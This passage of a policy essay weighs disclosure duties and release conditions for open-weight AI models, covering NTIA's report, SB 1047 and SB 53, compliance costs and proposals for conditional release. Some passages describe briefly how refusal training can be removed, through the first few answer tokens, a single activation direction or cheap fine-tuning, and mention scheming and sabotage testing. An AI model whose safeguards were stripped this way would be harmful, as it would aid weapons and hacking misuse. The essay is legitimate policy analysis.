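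The result also depends on which models are used for comparison. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, the company replied that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that defenders of open weights made much the same argument a month later. But a supplier can ban a customer who misuses a hosted model, so an open-weight model that is only as capable as a hosted one can still add risk by giving the same ability to people the supplier would have cut off.

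President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, whether the US government should restrict open weights. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if they grew. The Open Technology Institute, a civil society group that favours wide access to technology, welcomed this approach in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

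The NTIA's decision is a good argument against a ban, but not against disclosure duties. The agency also recommended encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures for both open and closed models. Monitoring depends on the information these provide. The NTIA admitted that it could offer little insight into future models, and that evidence for restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released dangerous models.

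The government then lost one of its sources of information. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had required developers of advanced models to report to the government, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

Marginal risk also has a weakness that gets worse with time. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack by a tenth compared with the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times as high:

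1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, warns of this effect. Ten companies might publish the ten models, each comparing its own with the one before, and none would be responsible for the total. A regulator could see the total if all ten had reported results from the same tests. This is a reason to require reports in a common format even from developers whose own releases add little.

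The safety report is also more cautious about openness than Tse and colleagues suggest. They cite it for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but the report limits this to models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", and their framework is for models near the frontier. For open-weight models generally, the report advises developers not to release them without evaluating the risks, including what people could do after removing the safeguards.

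When Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first open-weight model, in July 2026, it assessed the model's marginal risk and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Besides comparing dangerous abilities, it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

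Marginal risk is still the right test for a single release. But it was a stronger argument against imposing duties on developers when open models lagged well behind closed models and few people had tested them for dangerous abilities. Applying the test now requires knowing what the new model can do, and before release often only the developer knows that.

### Whether openness makes disclosure redundant

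A large group of companies defended open weights in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, July 2026). The signatories argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards. If outsiders can test a model themselves, a duty to write reports about it might seem redundant.

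According to Thinking Machines, outside researchers discovered how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. They found that a model's refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of its answer, and that someone can remove them by changing a single direction in the model's internal activity. These findings help attackers, but they also show regulators and companies, more clearly than any developer's report had, that refusals are not a reliable safeguard.

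Weights still leave out much of the information a regulator needs. Kapoor and colleagues, who generally favour openness, point out that access to weights makes some kinds of scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry them out. The weights also don't show where the training data came from, how the developer treated the people who labelled it or how much energy the training used. Without information about the data, outsiders can't properly interpret their own tests, since a model may score well on a benchmark either because it is capable or because the questions were in its training data.

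The developer of the open-weight model Inkling took safety testing seriously but still disclosed little in some areas. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) calls the model card much shorter than he has come to expect from American laboratories, and says he found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. Anyone can download the weights, but inspecting them won't uncover what that document left out.

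Outsiders also can't tell from the weights which tests a developer ran before release. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for how the model treats vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned copies of the model to comply with harmful requests. The public knows about this work only because Thinking Machines described it. Its post describes the results as in line with those of other open-weight models but omits the scores, so readers can't tell how close they were.

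Inkling is also large enough for the gap to matter in law. It has 41 billion active parameters, and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens, so the usual formula for training compute gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is just above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, although the margin of error could put it below. California's threshold is about nine times Inkling's estimated compute.

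Disclosure is redundant for facts that anyone can read from a model's files, such as the number of parameters. Lawmakers could drop these facts from the required documentation for open-weight models and ask instead about the training data, the tests before release and the reasons for publishing. This would shorten the paperwork without hiding anything from the public.

Scrutiny also takes skill, money and someone willing to act on the findings, and Tse and colleagues' case for openness depends on all three. A popular model from a large company will probably get enough scrutiny, but a less popular one with the same dangerous capabilities may not. A disclosure duty ensures that at least the developer has examined each model above the threshold.

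### What compliance costs and who can afford it

Kapoor and colleagues warn that some policy proposals would impose high compliance burdens on open developers. They especially criticize rules that make a developer responsible for what others do with its model, because they think open developers would find these difficult or impossible to follow. A disclosure duty avoids most of this problem because it covers facts the developer has or can find out before release, with incident reporting as the main exception.

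Figures for the compliance burden are hard to find, and neither Kapoor and colleagues nor the signatories of the July letter estimate it. A rough calculation can show how the burden varies with the size of the model. Suppose compliance takes six specialists working for a year, at $250,000 each, and a worst-case evaluation costs $1 million, for a total of $2.5 million. The table compares this with the cost of the main training run, assuming the same chips as before at $2 per chip-hour.

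| Training compute | Cost of the main run | $2.5 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $0.11 million | About 2,200% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $11 million | 22% |
| 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the example release) | $16 million | 15% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $112 million | 2% |

These shares overstate the burden because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But whatever their exact values, a developer at California's threshold would barely notice a fixed cost that would ruin a small laboratory at the AI Act's lower one.

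High thresholds therefore answer most of the complaint about small developers. None of the European or American laws requires a worst-case evaluation of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. Some developers of larger models could still struggle with the cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's whole Llama 2 series cost around $6 million. Meta could have found another $2.5 million, but a university that had raised $6 million for a similar project might not have. The Llama 2 models were well below 10²⁵ FLOP, but chips are getting cheaper, and universities may soon train models above that threshold that are far from the frontier. Lighter testing for models that are clearly weaker than existing open ones would help these universities more than an exemption based on the models' licence.

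Some critics suspect that large companies want these duties. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Even a rule that treats both kinds equally can cost open developers more, because they have to test what their models could do after others modify them, while closed developers can concentrate on the versions they run.

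The defenders of open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models. Any company with servers, including Amazon and Microsoft, can offer an open-weight model to its customers, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Both Amazon and Microsoft signed the July letter.

Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a duty is justified. Two more useful tests are whether the rule also covers closed models of the same ability and whether it leaves small developers alone. SB 53 passes both, because it has no special rules for open models and exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. A rule that required reports only from open-weight developers would fail the first test.

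The economic benefits at stake are as uncertain as the costs. Kapoor and colleagues say that their size is largely undocumented. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about open-weight AI. Nobody can yet calculate whether a particular disclosure duty would cost more than it saves.

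### Rivalry with China

The July letter followed the launch of Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models. Nvidia and Microsoft led the response. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed the letter by 2 August.

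The signatories argue that the United States will lead in AI only if its models spread through the whole economy, and that open weights are the way to achieve this. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they reject a ban and ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. They want it to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

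The letter doesn't mention disclosure duties, and some signatories have accepted them elsewhere. Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed the EU's code of practice. Of the other signatories, Meta rejected the code and Mozilla supports duties on large laboratories. The letter is therefore good evidence of broad opposition to a ban, but not of industry opposition to disclosure.

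The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which could still count against a duty before release. For open weights, that would mean waiting until the copies could no longer be recalled. Writing about catastrophic misuse in general, Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen it on a wide scale, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety.

Positions within the industry also moved quickly. On 22 July, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position at odds with advocates of open models. OpenAI joined the letter within days (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies published a different letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so a company's signature is weak evidence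 of what its researchers think.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But Anthropic wants the government to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei doubts that openness will always help defenders as much as attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing before release.

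Anthropic combined this with a call to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and to stop large-scale distillation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that this part of the argument is about which state holds the technology, not about safety. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the case for testing, because a modified American model could help a criminal as much as a modified Chinese one.

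Competition from China remains a concern, because a disclosure duty that applied only to American developers could reduce the total amount of information available. Filing reports might make American models come out later and cost more, and users might switch to Chinese models, which regulators know less about.

How likely this is depends on why people choose Chinese models now. The main reasons, according to the Manhattan Institute, are that Chinese models are cheap to use and that American companies release open models too rarely for developers to plan around them. Neither has much to do with disclosure. Even the $2.5 million in the calculation above would be a small expense for a company that could train at the frontier. Delay matters more, because a rule that made a developer wait several months for approval could lose it customers. But SB 53 only requires a report to be public by the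 day of release.

The duties also don't have to apply only to American developers. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 exempts foreign developers, although both are harder to enforce abroad. Some Chinese developers are taking similar steps voluntarily. Z.ai helped write a risk framework, and DeepSeek drew up conditions for releasing its strongest models, though it later took them offline. Neither company seems to think such work prevents it from competing.

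An American developer might gain by disclosing more. The Manhattan Institute notes that many Americans are uneasy about Chinese models, which independent tests have found easier to manipulate. A bank choosing a model could value a detailed risk report. The evidence for such a gain is weak so far. Popular models on Hugging Face don't seem to gain downloads from fuller documentation, though banks may look more carefully than most people who download a model.

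### Whether disclosure is enough

Özcan and colleagues think disclosure alone is inadequate for weights that nobody can take back after release. They want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They also point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another freely publishes a similar one.

Özcan and colleagues' main example is from 2025. Anthropic added safeguards to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which has open weights, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so the comparison is only suggestive. A more convincing example is Meta's release of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. California's later law wouldn't have required one, because the published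 Llama 4 models were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold.

California came close to adopting a stronger law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following month. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
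| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not forbidden |
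| Ability to shut the model down | Required for copies under the developer's control | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for later violations, in cases of actual or imminent harm | $1 million per violation |

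SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Two of the bill's provisions worried people who published open weights, though it didn't mention open weights as a separate category.

The first was the shutdown requirement. Early versions of the bill seemed to require developers to be able to switch off every copy of their models, which would have made open release impossible. Wiener amended it to cover only the copies a developer controlled.

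The second was responsibility for modified copies. Someone who modified a model would have become the responsible developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm. Since removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, the developer of an open model would have had to consider almost anything a stranger might do with it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would damage open-source development and academic research. Supporters answered that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million.

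The bill divided the AI industry, researchers and non-profits. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some that opposed it. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, campaigned against it. Among non-profits, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill, while Mozilla and EleutherAI raised concerns about its effects on open source.

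Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. This is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds, but it also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same threshold. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

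Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Li and two colleagues. Their 2025 report favoured transparency combined with outside verification. Wiener then built SB 53 around published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and Anthropic endorsed it. Disclosure was the part of SB 1047 that former opponents could agree on. That agreement makes disclosure politically durable, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough to prevent harm.

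For open weights, the most important provision lost was the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk, because no other provision in either text could have stopped a company from uploading a model. The loss of the yearly audit also matters, because nobody outside the company now has to check its account before publication.

The best argument against conditions on release is that nobody yet knows how to set them. Since no test can prove every modified version safe, a strict authority could refuse almost any capable model, and a lenient one could approve a model after testing it with only a weak attack. Özcan and colleagues themselves say that no common standard exists for deciding when open release is safe. Disclosure would give regulators the comparable results from many releases that they need to write such a standard. The risk is that someone publishes a very dangerous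 model while regulators are still learning how to write it.

### Proposals for conditional release

Several recent proposals offer alternatives to both unrestricted openness and a ban. They differ mainly in who decides and what incentive the developer has to comply.

| Proposal | Condition for publishing the weights | Who has to follow it | Alternative if the model doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
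| Thinking Machines | The company judges that the evidence supports it | Only the company itself | Hosted access or hosted fine-tuning |
| Manhattan Institute | The model passes independent risk evaluations | Laboratories that accept an antitrust exemption | The weights stay private |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer demonstrates safety against common standards | Developers of advanced models, once standards exist | Access for vetted researchers, or a controlled environment |

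Thinking Machines would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports at each stage. A supplier might first host a model for a small group of users, then open it to everyone under monitoring, and only later publish the weights. The company also suggests a stage in which users fine-tune a model with their own data while the weights stay on the supplier's servers. This allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the supplier can still watch for abuse and close accounts. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, although the reasoning is sound.

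The plan's weakness is that the company makes every decision itself. It has not yet settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it, but says it plans to publish a more detailed framework. A law could make such a plan more useful by requiring the developer to publish the conditions for each stage in advance and report whether the model met them.

AI laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without breaking antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving them this exemption if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent evaluations. This is the only one of the three proposals designed to produce more open models, and it gives American companies a reason to accept outside testing without a general mandate.

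The schedule could weaken the evaluations, because a laboratory that risked losing its exemption by missing a date would be under pressure to pass the model, and so would its evaluators. Congress could reduce that pressure by letting a laboratory keep the exemption when a model fails, provided the laboratory publishes the results. The exemption also gives no incentive to developers that don't want it, including any in China.

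Özcan and colleagues go furthest, proposing that government AI safety institutes develop thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Vetted researchers could still receive a model above a threshold, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records with them. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

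Defenders of open weights fear that last possibility most, because a few companies and governments would then control the strongest models. Vetted access is also only as secure as its least careful user, since one leaked copy would have the same effect as publication. Özcan and colleagues answer that the tiers can change as safeguards improve.

Suppose the testers of the example release find, as before, that a modified copy can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Under a pure disclosure duty, the developer could report this and publish the weights anyway. If the developer chose to follow Thinking Machines' approach, it would probably keep the model on its own servers. The Manhattan Institute's evaluators could withhold a pass, but that would matter only if the developer had accepted the trade. Under the tiered system, the developer could share the model with vetted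 researchers but not with everyone. In each case, someone has to know about this result before the weights are published, and only a legal duty to test and report would ensure that someone outside the company knows.
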